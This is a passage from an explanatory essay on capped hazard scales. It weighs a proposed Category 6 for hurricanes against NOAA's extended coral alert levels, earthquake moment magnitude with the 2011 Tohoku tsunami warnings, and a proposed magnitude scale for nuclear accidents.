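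Potential intensity describes conditions, and most storms never reach it because of wind shear (wind that changes with height) and other disturbances. The Gulf already has about 10 days a year when the limit is above 86 m/s, but no Gulf hurricane has reached that speed. Storms can also exceed the limit. *Alternative expression for the maximum potential intensity of tropical cyclones* (2021) describes this "superintensity", which occurs in real and simulated storms, as a long-standing research problem. Wehner and Kossin note that the theory could instead set the limit too high, because storms may become unstable at some speed and the theory leaves this out. They say the five recent storms suggest that this speed has not been reached yet. The 2.6 is therefore best read as growth in the opportunities for extreme storms, not as a forecast of how many will occur.

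Measurements of actual storms support the same conclusion. Mann cites an increase of about 12 percent in the wind speeds of the strongest tenth of hurricanes for each degree of ocean warming. Because power rises with the cube of wind speed, that is about 40 percent more power.

### What climate models project

Most climate models are too coarse to produce hurricanes. Wehner and Kossin used three of the few that can reach Category 5 winds.

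| Model | Category 6 storms in the present climate | Category 6 storms in a warmer climate | Change in the total number of tropical storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| fvCAM5 (United States) | None | Chance per year of 2% at 1.5 °C, 7% at 2 °C and 10% at 3 °C | 45% fewer at 3 °C |
| MRI-AGCM3.2 (Japan) | One in 25 simulated years | About a 50% chance per year at about 2.75 °C | 18% fewer |
| HiFLOR (United States) | About a 25% chance per year | Double at about 1.6 °C, quadruple at about 2 °C | 9% more |

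All three models produce more Category 6 storms as the world warms, even the two in which tropical storms as a whole become rarer. Their results have little else in common. At 2 °C of warming, fvCAM5 produces about one such storm every 14 years, while HiFLOR produces about one a year. The grid squares are 20 to 25 kilometres wide, too large to reproduce a hurricane's eyewall or its rapid strengthening, and Wehner and Kossin quote another researcher's view that models this coarse shouldn't produce realistic numbers of Category 4 and 5 storms at all. They respond that coarse models usually make the strongest storms too weak, so the real risk is probably higher. That reasoning fits fvCAM5, but HiFLOR already produces more Category 6 storms than the 42-year record contains. Wehner and Kossin advise against taking any of the projections too literally, and the projections support little more than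 the direction of change.

### Later storms and a deeper ocean

Lin's more recent work also considers how deep the warm water extends. A strong storm churns cooler water up to the surface, which weakens it. Where the warm water is deep, the churning brings up more warm water, and the storm keeps drawing heat from the sea. Lin finds that most Category 6 storms occur over two such regions, one east of the Philippines and Borneo and the other around Cuba, Hispaniola and Florida. Both have grown, and Lin's team attributes about 60 to 70 percent of the growth to human-caused warming. Lin calls the warm regions "necessary but not sufficient", since atmospheric conditions must also be favourable. Lin, Lien and colleagues (2026) were still presenting this work in May 2026, in *Category ‘6’ Tropical Cyclone Hot Spots in the Warming Climate*. Unlike Wehner and Kossin, Lin wants weather agencies to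 recognise Category 6 so that cities can plan for it.

Hurricane Melissa then came within a few miles per hour of the proposed Category 6 threshold. It struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025, and the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025) put its winds at 185 mph. The center's final report raised the peak to 190 mph, matching Hurricane Allen of 1980, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Hurricane Melissa ties record for strongest storm in Atlantic history*. The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026) reports 95 deaths across the region and $8.8 billion in losses in Jamaica.

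| Storm | Peak wind (mph) | Lin's Category 6 (from 184 mph) | Wehner and Kossin's Category 6 (above 192 mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patricia, 2015 | 215 | Yes | Yes |
| Haiyan, Meranti, Goni and Surigae, 2013–2021 | 195 | Yes | Yes |
| Allen, 1980, and Melissa, 2025 | 190 | Yes | No |
| Wilma, 2005 | 185 | Yes | No |
| Champi, 2026 | 184 | On the line | No |

Whether the Atlantic has had a Category 6 hurricane depends on how the scale is extrapolated. Extending it in equal percentage steps would put the threshold just under 190 mph, so Allen and Melissa would narrowly qualify.

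Wind measurements are less precise than any of these lines. *Category 5 Hurricane Melissa makes landfall on Jamaica*, from CIMSS, a satellite institute at the University of Wisconsin, reports that an automated satellite method put Melissa at 185 knots, as strong as Patricia and the highest value the method had ever given. A satellite radar image from a few hours before landfall showed 143 knots, barely a Category 5. The radar may have missed the peak because it caught only one moment, but the final figure of 190 mph (165 knots) is still 20 knots below the automated estimate. An error that large matters for the four typhoons that clear the line by 3 knots, because regular research and forecasting flights into western Pacific storms ended in 1987. The error could go either way, and Mersereau thinks satellites may have underestimated Haiyan, which no aircraft measured.

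The run of storms above 192 mph has also paused. Scientific American's *Is It Time to Classify Hurricanes as Category 6?* (2025) still counted five after Melissa. At the end of July 2026, *Earth Is On Track to Break the All-Time Record for Category 5* (Lapointe, 2026) reported that a powerful El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, had put the world ahead of the pace of 1997, which holds the record with 12 Category 5 storms. By 20 October there had been seven. The strongest, Super Typhoon Champi, peaked at 296 km/h (184 mph), according to The Weather Network's *296 km/h* (2026). At the rate of 2013 to 2021, two or three more storms above 192 mph would have come by then. If that rate had persisted, a gap this long would have had about a 7 percent chance, which suggests that the nine-year cluster was partly luck. The gap is only weak evidence against the long-term increase, which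 Lin's larger count and the potential intensity figures support better.

### Coral alerts: a scale that grew

NOAA Coral Reef Watch uses satellites to monitor the heat that makes corals bleach, or expel the algae that feed them. It measures this heat in degree heating weeks. For each of the past 84 days, the program calculates how many degrees the water was above the reef's usual summer maximum. It ignores differences under 1 °C, adds up the rest and divides by seven. A reef that spends eight weeks at 1.5 °C above its usual maximum accumulates 12 degree heating weeks.

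Until late 2023 the highest alert was Level 2, which began at 8 degree heating weeks and had no upper limit. That year's marine heatwaves took reefs in the eastern tropical Pacific and the Caribbean far past that threshold, and observers in the water confirmed the damage. On 15 December 2023 the program added three levels. Slides from NOAA (2024) give their thresholds and expected effects.

| Alert level | Degree heating weeks | Expected effect |
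|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4–8 | Bleaching across the reef |
| 2 | 8–12 | Bleaching across the reef, with death of heat-sensitive corals |
| 3 | 12–16 | Death of corals of several species |
| 4 | 16–20 | Death of more than 50% of corals |
| 5 | 20 or more | Death of more than 80% of corals |

The coral heat alert scale was easy to extend because its measure of heat stress had kept rising above Level 2. Level 1 was already four units wide, so further steps of four were the obvious choice. *NOAA Coral Reef Watch extends alert scale following extreme coral heat stress* (2024) includes maps of October 2023 on both scales. Large areas that are all Level 2 on the old map fall into several levels on the new one. Each level also has its own expected outcome for the reef, whereas Categories 4 and 5 on the hurricane scale are already both described as "catastrophic".

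A drawback of the extension is that Level 2 now sounds less severe. On the old scale, a Level 2 alert meant severe, widespread bleaching and death. The new label mentions only the death of heat-sensitive corals, although Level 2 still begins at the same amount of heat. NOAA warns in its slides that severe mortality can still occur at Level 2, especially where a reef experiences such heat for the first time, as the northern Great Barrier Reef did in 2016. A manager who remembers only the numbers could also take a 2 out of 5 less seriously than the old 2 out of 2.

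NOAA added Levels 3 to 5 before anyone had decided what to do differently at them. Reef managers around the world had written their response plans around Levels 1 and 2. Coral Reef Watch told them that everything they would have done at Level 2 still applied, and that they might need to discuss what the new levels should call for. A month later, De La Cour (2024) repeated this in *Introducing Bleaching Alert Levels 3-5*, sent to a mailing list of reef scientists and managers, and asked for feedback. At that point, the case for the new levels was that they gave better information about how much of a reef was likely to die.

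Level 5 has no upper limit either, so reefs at 21 and 35 degree heating weeks get the same alert. This does little harm, because the two reefs can differ by at most a fifth of their corals. Simpson's argument for stopping at Category 5 works here, since the levels continue until few corals are left to lose. The measure itself is also limited, because it adds up heat over only the past 12 weeks. Under steady heat of 1.5 °C above the usual maximum, the total reaches 18 after 12 weeks and stays there, however long the heat lasts.

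## The case for leaving the last category as it is

Opponents of a Category 6 for hurricanes want people to decide what they would do differently at that level before it is added. NOAA added its new coral alert levels before reef managers had made that decision. Jon Porter, chief meteorologist at AccuWeather, argues that a scale has value only if it helps people, and he sees no need for a sixth category.

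### When the right decision is the same

Suppose a family lives in a timber house near the beach and a Category 5 hurricane is due tomorrow, with winds of either 165 mph or 200 mph. The table shows how bad each choice would be, in invented units that combine money, trouble and the risk of death.

| The family's choice | Storm of 165 mph | Storm of 200 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 40 | 90 |

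Staying for the stronger storm is more than twice as dangerous, but the family should leave in both cases. Calling it Category 6 instead of Category 5 would be accurate but would not change what they should do.

The same point holds for any numbers of this kind. Let *C* be the cost of leaving, *W* the cost of staying for the weaker storm, *S* the cost of staying for the stronger one, and *p* the chance that the storm is the stronger one. The value of knowing which storm is coming is the expected cost without that knowledge minus the expected cost with it:

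value = min(*C*, (1 − *p*)*W* + *pS*) − [(1 − *p*) min(*C*, *W*) + *p* min(*C*, *S*)].

If *W* and *S* are both larger than *C*, each half of the expression equals *C* and the value is zero. Making *S* a hundred times larger doesn't change this. A boundary between two levels is useful to the family only at the point where staying starts to cost more than leaving, and for a timber house on the coast that point is well below Category 5.

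Mark Bourassa, a meteorologist at Florida State University, makes a related argument in Gizmodo's *Do We Really Need a Category 6 for Hurricanes?* He says people who won't or can't leave for a Category 3 or 4 storm usually won't or can't leave for a stronger one. His claim is about how people behave, while the table covers what they should do. The claim is plausible for people with no car or nowhere to go, but less obviously true of people who are merely reluctant.

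But the family isn't the only user of the forecast. A hospital in a strong building, for example, may have to decide whether to move its patients, some of whom might die on the journey.

| The hospital's choice | Storm of 165 mph | Storm of 200 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Move the patients | 10 | 10 |
| Keep them in | 1 | 60 |

If one Category 5 storm in ten is the stronger kind, a director who hears only "Category 5" should keep the patients in, with an average loss of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60 = 6.9. A director who can tell the storms apart moves the patients only for the stronger kind, and the average loss falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. Knowing which kind of storm is coming therefore reduces the hospital's average loss by 5 units, although it did not reduce the family's.

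A hospital director doesn't need a Category 6 to learn how strong a hurricane's winds are, because forecasters publish the wind speed along with the category. A new level would help only people who hear the category and don't check the speed.

### Category 5 is already "catastrophic"

Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, asks in Gizmodo what a Category 6 warning could add at landfall, since a Category 5 warning already means that the storm will destroy a high percentage of framed homes and leave most of the area uninhabitable for weeks or months. He also sees no advantage in dividing Category 5 further, because only about 5 percent of the world's named storms since 1980 have reached it. In the Associated Press story *Dial it up to Category 6*, McNoldy, former Federal Emergency Management Agency director Craig Fugate and atmospheric scientist Kristen Corbosiero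 said they saw no need for a sixth category. Corbosiero added that she might change her mind when a rapidly strengthening storm in the Gulf reaches that level.

The storm record supports keeping Category 5 as the top level. Only Patricia would officially have passed Wehner and Kossin's threshold, and it weakened before it came ashore. No American coastal town would yet have received a Category 6 warning.

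Daniel Brown, who runs the hurricane specialist unit at the National Hurricane Center, goes further and says damage "can't get any worse than 'Catastrophic'". But catastrophic damage can get worse. The center also calls Category 4 damage catastrophic, so Brown's reasoning would justify removing Category 5 too. McNoldy's argument is better because it is based on what happens to framed houses, though it doesn't cover the stronger buildings Mann pointed to.

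### Most of the deaths are from water

The National Hurricane Center mainly objects that the category describes the wrong danger. *New data from the past ten years reveal increased prominence of freshwater*, by Brennan, Brown and Pope, gives the center's figures for direct deaths in the United States, meaning deaths from the forces of the storm itself. The figures leave out Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico, for which no one has established specific causes of death.

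| Cause of direct deaths | 1963–2012 | 2013–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Storm surge | 49% | 11% |
| Flooding from rain | 27% | 57% |
| Surf and rip currents | 6% | 15% |
| Accidents at sea | 6% | 3% |
| Wind | 8% | 12% |
| Tornadoes and other causes | 4% | 3% |

Water accounts for 88 percent of the deaths in the earlier period and 86 percent in the later one. The newest count, *Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities* (Muller, Idzik and colleagues, 2026), covers 1963 to 2024 and attributes 36 percent of deaths to rain flooding and 33 percent to surge.

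Hurricane categories are based on wind speed, so they can mislead people about flooding. Forecasters downgraded Hurricane Florence from Category 4 to Category 1 before it reached the Carolinas in 2018. In *Category 6-level hurricanes are already here, a new study says* (Yoder and Bittle, 2024), Jennifer Collins, a geoscientist at the University of South Florida, says some evacuees then returned home and met severe flooding. She thinks people do react to a Category 5 and that the failures occur at lower categories. Marshall Shepherd of the University of Georgia argues in the same article that adding a Category 6 would only make the miscommunication worse.

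The center's alternative is a separate warning for each hazard. The center introduced real-time surge maps in 2014 and a surge watch and warning in 2017, and other parts of the National Weather Service issue flood warnings and outlooks for excessive rain. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald reported that Michael Brennan, the center's director, called the scale a relic at a public meeting. He said that thirty years ago, forecasters could tell people almost nothing beyond a storm's current strength.

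These warnings also avoid two weaknesses of the category. The category is one number for the whole storm, like an earthquake's magnitude, while the surge maps show how many feet of water to expect on each stretch of coast, which is closer to an earthquake's intensity. David Ropeik asked for similar information about nuclear accidents, describing conditions where people live. A forecast in feet also has no top level, so it can't saturate as Category 5 does.

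It is harder to show that the surge warnings have saved lives, because most surge deaths come from a few storms. *Spaghetti models, rapid intensification, storm surge. Confused?* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, credits warnings and education for the fall in surge deaths. But the earlier period includes Katrina, which came ashore in 2005 as a Category 3 and killed more than 1,800 people, and a decade without such a storm would have a lower share of surge deaths under any warning system. Lowry points out that Hurricane Ian alone caused 41 of the 50 surge deaths since 2013, although the center had published new surge maps every few hours as Ian approached in 2022.

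The figures for direct deaths also understate the harm wind does. Brennan and colleagues found nearly as many indirect deaths as direct ones in 2013–2022, three-quarters of them after major hurricanes. About a third of the indirect deaths came from carbon monoxide, electrical accidents and heat after the storm, dangers that often follow a long power cut. Wind contributes to many of those deaths by bringing down power lines, although the center's table doesn't count them as wind deaths.

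Even if wind killed nobody, the argument would show only that people need better information about water, and they could still get it if there were a Category 6 for wind. Wehner told Yoder and Bittle that he and Kossin weren't trying to fix the scale's other problems, and Bourassa accepts that forecasters could work on all of these improvements at once. The center's stronger point is that people pay limited attention to a forecast, and a new category would draw more of that attention to the wind.

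Collins proposes a different remedy, the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, which she helped develop. It rates wind, surge and rain from 1 to 5 and gives the storm an overall category no lower than the highest of the three. Florence at landfall rates 1 for wind, 4 for surge and 5 for rain, so it is a 5 overall. Collins tells Gizmodo that the wind scale doesn't need a Category 6, yet her own scale has one, for storms with at least two hazards at 5, or two at 4 and one at 5. A storm with 200 mph winds and little water would stay at 5. According to WBRZ, supporters of the combined scale say forecasters should improve the single scale because people are used to having one. McNoldy thinks no single number can express the threats of a hurricane. They disagree about how many numbers people can use, but neither side wants a higher category for wind alone.

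### Whether a Category 6 would make Category 5 sound mild

Kim Wood, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Arizona, worries that adding a sixth category could draw even more attention away from devastating storms in lower categories. *A Category 6 hurricane?* (Ebbs, Gewecke and Jacobo, 2024) reports the same concern from other experts, who fear that some people would not evacuate for a Category 4 or 5 storm if there were a Category 6. Shepherd adds that people have learned from decades of forecasts that 5 is the strongest category.

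None of them offers data, and nobody appears to have tested the effect directly on hurricane categories. The coral alerts show that a label can lose force when levels are added above it, but not that managers responded less. Florence shows that people relax when a storm's category drops, which is different from adding a level above an unchanged Category 5. Jennifer Marlon of Yale's climate communication program, who also offers no data, thinks a Category 6 would help by showing coastal residents that their past experience of storms is a poor guide to future ones.

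The concern still deserves some weight because it applies to most Category 5 storms. Of the 197 that Wehner and Kossin counted, five would have become Category 6 and 192 would have kept a label that was no longer the highest, a ratio of about 1 to 38. Even a small loss of urgency for each of the 192 could therefore outweigh a large gain for each of the five. Experiments would be needed to measure the size of either effect.

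### What building codes do above 157 mph

Simpson called winds above 155 mph "immaterial". We can test this against building codes, because engineers have to choose the wind speed a building must withstand. If he was right, engineers should have no reason to distinguish between speeds above the Category 5 threshold.

The comparison requires a conversion because hurricane categories use wind averaged over one minute above open water, while American building codes use three-second gusts above open land. The main American standard, ASCE 7 from the American Society of Civil Engineers, equates a sustained 129 mph over water with a gust of about 142 mph over land, according to a passage that the engineer wb.c quotes on the Eng-Tips forum. At that ratio of 1.10, the Category 5 threshold corresponds to a gust of about 173 mph, and Wehner and Kossin's Category 6 threshold to about 211 mph.

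*Building Design Wind Limits vs. Hurricane Wind Categories* (Florida International University, 2021) gives the design gusts for Miami-Dade County. The last column of the table converts them using the ratio of 1.10.

| Building in Miami-Dade | Design gust (mph) | Equivalent hurricane wind (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Farm buildings and minor storage | 165 | 150 |
| Houses and most other buildings | 175 | 159 |
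| Most university buildings | 186 | 169 |
| Emergency operations centres and other essential buildings | 195 | 177 |

A house must withstand roughly the weakest Category 5 storm, and an emergency centre must withstand winds about 18 mph faster. The university also has a residence hall with a design gust of 186 mph, except in the part that serves as a public shelter, where it is 226 mph. The shelter's design gust converts to a sustained wind of about 205 mph, well into Category 6. The conversion is uncertain, however. *Relation Between Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Scale Wind Speeds and Peak 3-s Gust Speeds*, by Simiu, Vickery and Kareem, reports a ratio of gust to sustained wind of only 1.03 from one model. That ratio raises all the equivalent speeds and puts even the farm buildings within Category 5.

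Nuclear regulators consider even stronger winds. The NRC's *Design-Basis Hurricane and Hurricane Missiles for Nuclear Power Plants* (2011) gives designers of new reactors gust speeds to plan for that have a one-in-10-million chance of being exceeded each year. The agency's contractors estimated those speeds by simulating the equivalent of 10 million years of hurricanes.

Simpson was wrong about decisions that people make in advance. But the engineers who make them don't need a Category 6, because they work in miles per hour. The NRC lets designers interpolate between the lines on its wind maps, which is more precise than any category. FIU subtitled its comparison "Apples vs. Oranges" to stop people from reading design winds as hurricane categories.

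Engineers could use the finding behind Category 6, that extreme winds are becoming more likely, without adding the category. The current ASCE 7 wind maps rely on historical data, although most structures last 50 to 100 years, according to the National Council of Structural Engineers Associations' *Structural Engineering for Hurricanes FAQ* (2022). Engineers are working on wind loads that account for climate change for the 2028 edition. The *ASCE 7-22 Wind Loads Fact Sheet* notes that design winds in peninsular Florida have effectively stayed the same since the 2010 code.

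### Ratings after the storm

People also use ratings after a storm, when evacuation decisions are over. Bourassa concedes that his arguments against a Category 6 "aren't particularly fair", because the new category seems to be meant for record keeping. Wehner told Ebbs and colleagues that the National Hurricane Center's view was "completely appropriate", so the two sides are closer than the headlines suggested.

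Yet records don't depend on categories either, since agencies store each storm's peak wind. Researchers can also use a different measure. Klotzbach, Needham and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum pressure outperforms maximum wind speed in predicting hurricane storm surge, damage*, found that a hurricane's lowest air pressure predicts surge, damage and deaths better than its wind speed does. The category does matter for insurance if a contract names it. A policy that paid a fixed sum for any Category 5 landfall would pay the same for winds of 160 mph and 200 mph. A Category 6 could correct that, but so could a contract that named the wind speed.

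The argument for adding no higher level holds when a rating serves one kind of user with one decision to make, and the top level already calls for the fullest response that user can give, as it does for the family near the beach. It fails when the rating also serves users like the hospital, whose best choice changes above the top level's threshold, or when people who have already responded could still do more. Hurricane forecasting can tolerate this problem because the wind speed is always available to anyone who needs it. When only the level is published, users whose decisions change above that threshold have nothing else to consult.

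## The case for a measure without an upper limit: earthquakes and nuclear releases

Hurricane forecasters publish the wind speed beside the category. In the late 1970s, seismologists went further and converted the measured quantity directly into a rating on a scale with no upper limit. Their older magnitude scales also had no formal upper limit, but the values on those scales stopped increasing with size among the largest earthquakes.

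### Why the older magnitudes stop rising

Each older magnitude is based on the height of seismic waves near a single period, the time between crests. Richter's local magnitude and the body-wave magnitude, which uses waves that travel through the Earth's interior, use periods of about one second. The surface-wave magnitude uses waves that travel along the ground with a period of about 20 seconds.

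A rupture that runs along a fault at 3 kilometres per second takes 100 seconds to cover 300 kilometres, and each stretch sends out waves as it slips. Stretches that slip 10 seconds apart send out 20-second waves half a cycle apart, so the crests from one meet the troughs from the other. A longer rupture therefore makes the 20-second waves last longer without making them much taller, so a magnitude based on their height barely rises. The added energy goes into longer-period waves, which the scale does not measure.

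Okal's *Energy and Magnitude* describes how the flattening happens in steps. The area that breaks grows with the square of a rupture's length, and the distance it slips grows in proportion to the length, so their product, which sets the size of the earthquake, grows with the cube of the length. Wave height also grows with the cube of the length as long as the whole earthquake ends within one wave period. But three durations grow with the rupture too: the time the break takes to run the length of the fault, the time each point takes to finish slipping, and the time the break takes to cross the fault's width. Each duration that exceeds the wave period reduces the exponent for wave height by one.

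| Durations longer than the wave period | Wave height grows with | Rise in magnitude when the earthquake is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| None | Length cubed | 1 |
| One | Length squared | 2/3 |
| Two | Length | 1/3 |
| All three | Nothing | 0 |

By this theory, the 20-second surface-wave scale levels off at about 8.2. In *A Moment Magnitude Scale*, Hanks and Kanamori (1979) gave about 8.3 as the highest value reported until then, and put the ceilings for local and body-wave magnitudes near 7. The largest local magnitude from more than 40 years of routine measurement in southern California was 6.8, although one later recalculation from distant stations reached 7.2. Okal's theoretical ceiling for body waves is lower, about 6.0, if seismologists measure them strictly at a period of one second. Higher values probably come from readings at longer periods.

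Hanks and Kanamori write that, above its ceiling, a magnitude reflects "only limiting conditions on localized failure along crustal fault zones". It measures how hard a small patch of fault can shake the ground, which is much the same in a magnitude 8 earthquake as in a magnitude 9.

### From seismic moment to magnitude

The replacement starts from the seismic moment, *M*₀, which is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area of fault that broke and by the average distance it slipped. Seismologists can estimate it from waves whose periods are long compared with the duration of even a huge rupture, or from evidence of fault movement in the ground. Hanks and Kanamori list a magnitude of 7.9 for California's Fort Tejon earthquake of 1857, using moments that include one from a study of past movement on the San Andreas fault.

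Kanamori (1977), in *The energy release in great earthquakes*, converted moment into energy. When a fault slips, it releases energy stored in the strained rock. If the stress on the fault falls by Δσ and the rock has stiffness μ, the energy released is

*E* = (Δσ / 2μ) × *M*₀ ≈ *M*₀ / 20,000.

The ratio is nearly constant because the fall in stress is similar in most shallow earthquakes. Kanamori then put this energy into the formula that seismologists already used to link energy to surface-wave magnitude, log₁₀ *E* = 1.5*M* + 11.8, with energy in ergs. The logarithm of 20,000 is 4.3, so

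log₁₀ *M*₀ − 4.3 = 1.5*M* + 11.8,

and therefore

*M* = (2/3) log₁₀ *M*₀ − 10.7,

with *M*₀ in dyne-centimetres. This is moment magnitude. A tenfold increase in moment always adds two-thirds of a unit, however large the earthquake already is, and one whole unit means about 32 times the moment and the energy.

Hanks and Kanamori noticed that the formula already matched the older scales in the ranges where those scales worked. Other researchers had compared seismic moments with surface-wave magnitudes between about 5 and 7.5 and found the same relationship. A comparison with local magnitudes between 3 and 7 in southern California had given nearly the same formula, with a constant of 16.0 instead of 16.1. One formula could therefore replace both scales and leave the magnitudes of most catalogued earthquakes roughly unchanged.

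Okal is sceptical about the energy formula in this derivation. Seismologists usually cite three publications for it, but none of them contains it in that exact form. Gutenberg and Richter kept lowering the slope for more than 20 years, and the final value of 1.5 depended on assumptions that modern theory doesn't support well. In theory the slope should be 1 for small earthquakes and 1.5 for moderate ones, then rise without limit as the old magnitude saturates. Kanamori in effect extended the middle stretch as a straight line. This convention is harmless for ranking earthquakes, because a larger moment always gets a higher number.

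Okal's more practical complaint is that one number can't describe every earthquake. Some radiate much more or less energy than expected from their moment, and he wants seismologists to report energy separately. The Desert Hot Springs earthquake of 1948 was 6.5 on the local scale but 6.0 by moment, which Hanks and Kanamori think may be due to an unusually large fall in stress. The older magnitudes can still be useful below their ceilings, even with an unbounded scale available.

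### Chile goes up and San Francisco goes down

| Earthquake | Older magnitude | Seismic moment (dyne-centimetres) | Moment magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kern County, California, 1952 | 7.2 (local) | 2 × 10²⁷ | 7.5 |
| San Francisco, 1906 | 8¼ (surface-wave) | 4 × 10²⁷ | 7.7 |
| Chile, 1960 | about 8.5 (surface-wave) | about 2 × 10³⁰ | 9.5 |

San Francisco's moment of 4 × 10²⁷ has a logarithm of 27.6. Two-thirds of that is 18.4, and subtracting 10.7 gives a magnitude of 7.7. The table's moment for Chile comes from running the formula backwards from Kanamori's magnitude of 9.5. The old surface-wave magnitude of 8.5 would imply a moment about 32 times smaller.

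In the old figures, Chile was a quarter of a unit above San Francisco, equivalent to about 2.4 times the energy. In the new ones, it is 1.8 units above, or about 500 times the energy. Saturation explains why Chile's old magnitude was too low, but not why San Francisco's was too high, because saturation can only lower a magnitude. San Francisco's was an overestimate, which seismologists discovered because they were recalculating every large earthquake from the same physical quantity. The new value for San Francisco also had to be revised. Hanks and Kanamori's moment was about two and a half times smaller than the one Kanamori had used two years before, which lowers the magnitude by 0.27.

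Kanamori had listed three dozen earthquakes between 1904 and 1969 that were larger than San Francisco's, and Hanks and Kanamori's smaller estimate of San Francisco's moment lengthened the list. They also found that the three "great" Californian earthquakes on record had magnitudes between 7.7 and 7.9, which suggested that California might have a real upper limit near 8. Such a limit is physically plausible because the faults there break only to a depth of 15 to 20 kilometres and for at most several hundred kilometres. A scale that levelled off at 8.3 everywhere could not have supported this argument convincingly, because a limit in the Earth would have looked the same as a limit in the scale.

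The new measure also changed the picture of past earthquake activity. Kanamori found that earthquakes released over ten times as much energy per year from 1950 to 1965 as they had from 1920 to 1950 or would from 1965 to 1976. Surface-wave magnitudes had shown an entirely different pattern. Moderate and large earthquakes became much less frequent between 1945 and 1965, so counting events did not reveal the most energetic period in the record.

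### The first three minutes of the Tohoku earthquake

A practical weakness of moment magnitude is that it takes time to calculate. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) aims to issue tsunami warnings within about three minutes, because waves can reach the Japanese coast a few minutes after an earthquake. To estimate magnitude that quickly, it uses seismic waves with periods of up to about five seconds. Ozaki (2011) acknowledges in *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake* that the resulting magnitude saturates for earthquakes substantially larger than 8.

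On 11 March 2011, the fast method gave a magnitude of 7.9 for an earthquake that turned out to be 9.0, which releases about 45 times as much energy. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013), forecasters considered 7.9 appropriate because researchers had expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that region. They looked up the matching simulation in a database and issued the tsunami heights it predicted.

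| Time | Information JMA had | Forecast height, Miyagi | Forecast height, Iwate and Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:46 | Earthquake begins | | |
| 14:49–14:50 | Fast magnitude of 7.9 | 6 m | 3 m |
| 15:14 | Rapid rise in sea level at a buoy off Iwate | Over 10 m | 6 m |
| 15:30–15:31 | Further sea-level readings | Over 10 m | Over 10 m |
| About 15:40 | Moment magnitude of 8.8 from overseas instruments | Unchanged | Unchanged |

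The full forecast for Iwate and Fukushima came at around 15:30, about when the first large waves reached the coast. JMA had tried to calculate a moment magnitude after 15 minutes, but the shaking had overloaded most of the sensitive seismometers in Japan. By the time it had a figure from instruments abroad, forecasters had raised the warnings using sea-level readings. Two days later, JMA revised its magnitude estimate from 8.8 to 9.0.

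The tide gauges failed as well. The one at Ofunato had recorded 8.0 metres when its data stopped, but marks nearby showed that the water had reached as much as 16 metres. JMA now adds "or higher" to several of that day's gauge readings.

About 20,000 people died or went missing in the disaster. JMA thinks that the low forecast may have led some people to expect the sea walls to hold and "possibly contributed to delays in evacuation". It says the same about an early bulletin that reported a first wave of 0.2 metres. JMA later raised the forecast, but a Cabinet Office survey, described in the news report *Agency to issue tsunami warnings based on worst-case scenarios*, found that 63 percent of evacuees in Iwate and 74 percent in Miyagi did not know this. The survey does not show how many would have left sooner if they had known.

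JMA changed its procedure in March 2013. It still issues a warning within about three minutes, but it now checks whether its fast magnitude estimate could be too low. One check looks at waves with periods of 200 to 1,000 seconds. Another uses the size of the area that shook strongly, which was around 700 kilometres across in the 2011 earthquake and 300 kilometres across in a magnitude 8.0 earthquake in 2003. A third estimates magnitude from the movement of the ground and would have given 8.8 within 140 seconds in 2011, in time for the first warning.

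If the checks raise doubts, forecasters assume the largest earthquake they expect in that area, or a maximum magnitude fixed beforehand. They describe the expected wave as "Huge" or "High" and give no height in metres until they have better data, usually after about 15 minutes. JMA does this because a second warning may not get through, for instance if the power has failed. Scientific American's *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates* describes this as giving up precision to avoid misunderstanding. Some warnings will be too high, but they should be corrected within minutes. In 2011 the warnings were too low, and they stayed too low for as long as many people had to escape.

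The IAEA similarly advised officials to say "at least" level 5 when rating nuclear events. JMA goes further by telling forecasters what to assume above the point where they trust the instrument. It also installed 80 seismometers that can record a huge earthquake without overloading, so that forecasters need not rely on the assumption for long.

### A magnitude for nuclear accidents

David Smythe, an emeritus professor of geophysics at the University of Glasgow, wanted a scale for nuclear accidents like the moment magnitude scale for earthquakes. In *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale*, Smythe (2011) complained that INES is undefined above level 7, that the IAEA designed it for public relations, and that it confuses magnitude with intensity. He was not a neutral critic, as he was campaigning at the time against a planned nuclear waste repository in north-west England.

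His Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale takes one input, the amount of radioactive material released to the air, *R*, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent:

*M* = log₁₀(20*R*).

The factor of 20 aligns Smythe's scale with INES. A release of 500 TBq, the top of INES level 4, scores exactly 4.0, and 50,000 TBq, where level 7 begins, scores 6.0. Larger releases continue to score higher. The scale's decimals also avoid a problem with adding levels to INES. When Japan's estimate of the Fukushima release roughly doubled in 2011, an extended INES would have moved the accident up a whole level. On Smythe's scale, any doubling adds 0.3, whatever the size of the release. Smythe proposed keeping Roman numerals for a separate intensity scale based on the radiation dose at a particular place.

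Smythe calculated magnitudes for 33 accidents over 60 years. Four were between 7.3 and 8.0, and the other 29 were 5.2 or lower. He concluded that accidents reaching about magnitude 5 tend to escalate into catastrophes, and that the world should expect one of magnitude 7 or more every 12 to 15 years. Counting the two accidents rated level 7 on INES in those 60 years gives a rate of one every 30 years.

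The surprise among the four is Three Mile Island, at 7.9, almost level with Chernobyl. Smythe gives its release as 3.7 million TBq. But he also says that he uses the IAEA's conversion factors, and those count noble gases as effectively zero because the body hardly absorbs them and they disperse. Nearly everything that escaped from Three Mile Island was noble gas. The NRC's *Summary of Gaseous Releases to the Environment at TMI* lists 14.17 curies of iodine-131 over the two months after the accident began, which is about 0.5 TBq. By the IAEA's rules, then,

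*M* = log₁₀(20 × 0.5) = 1.0.

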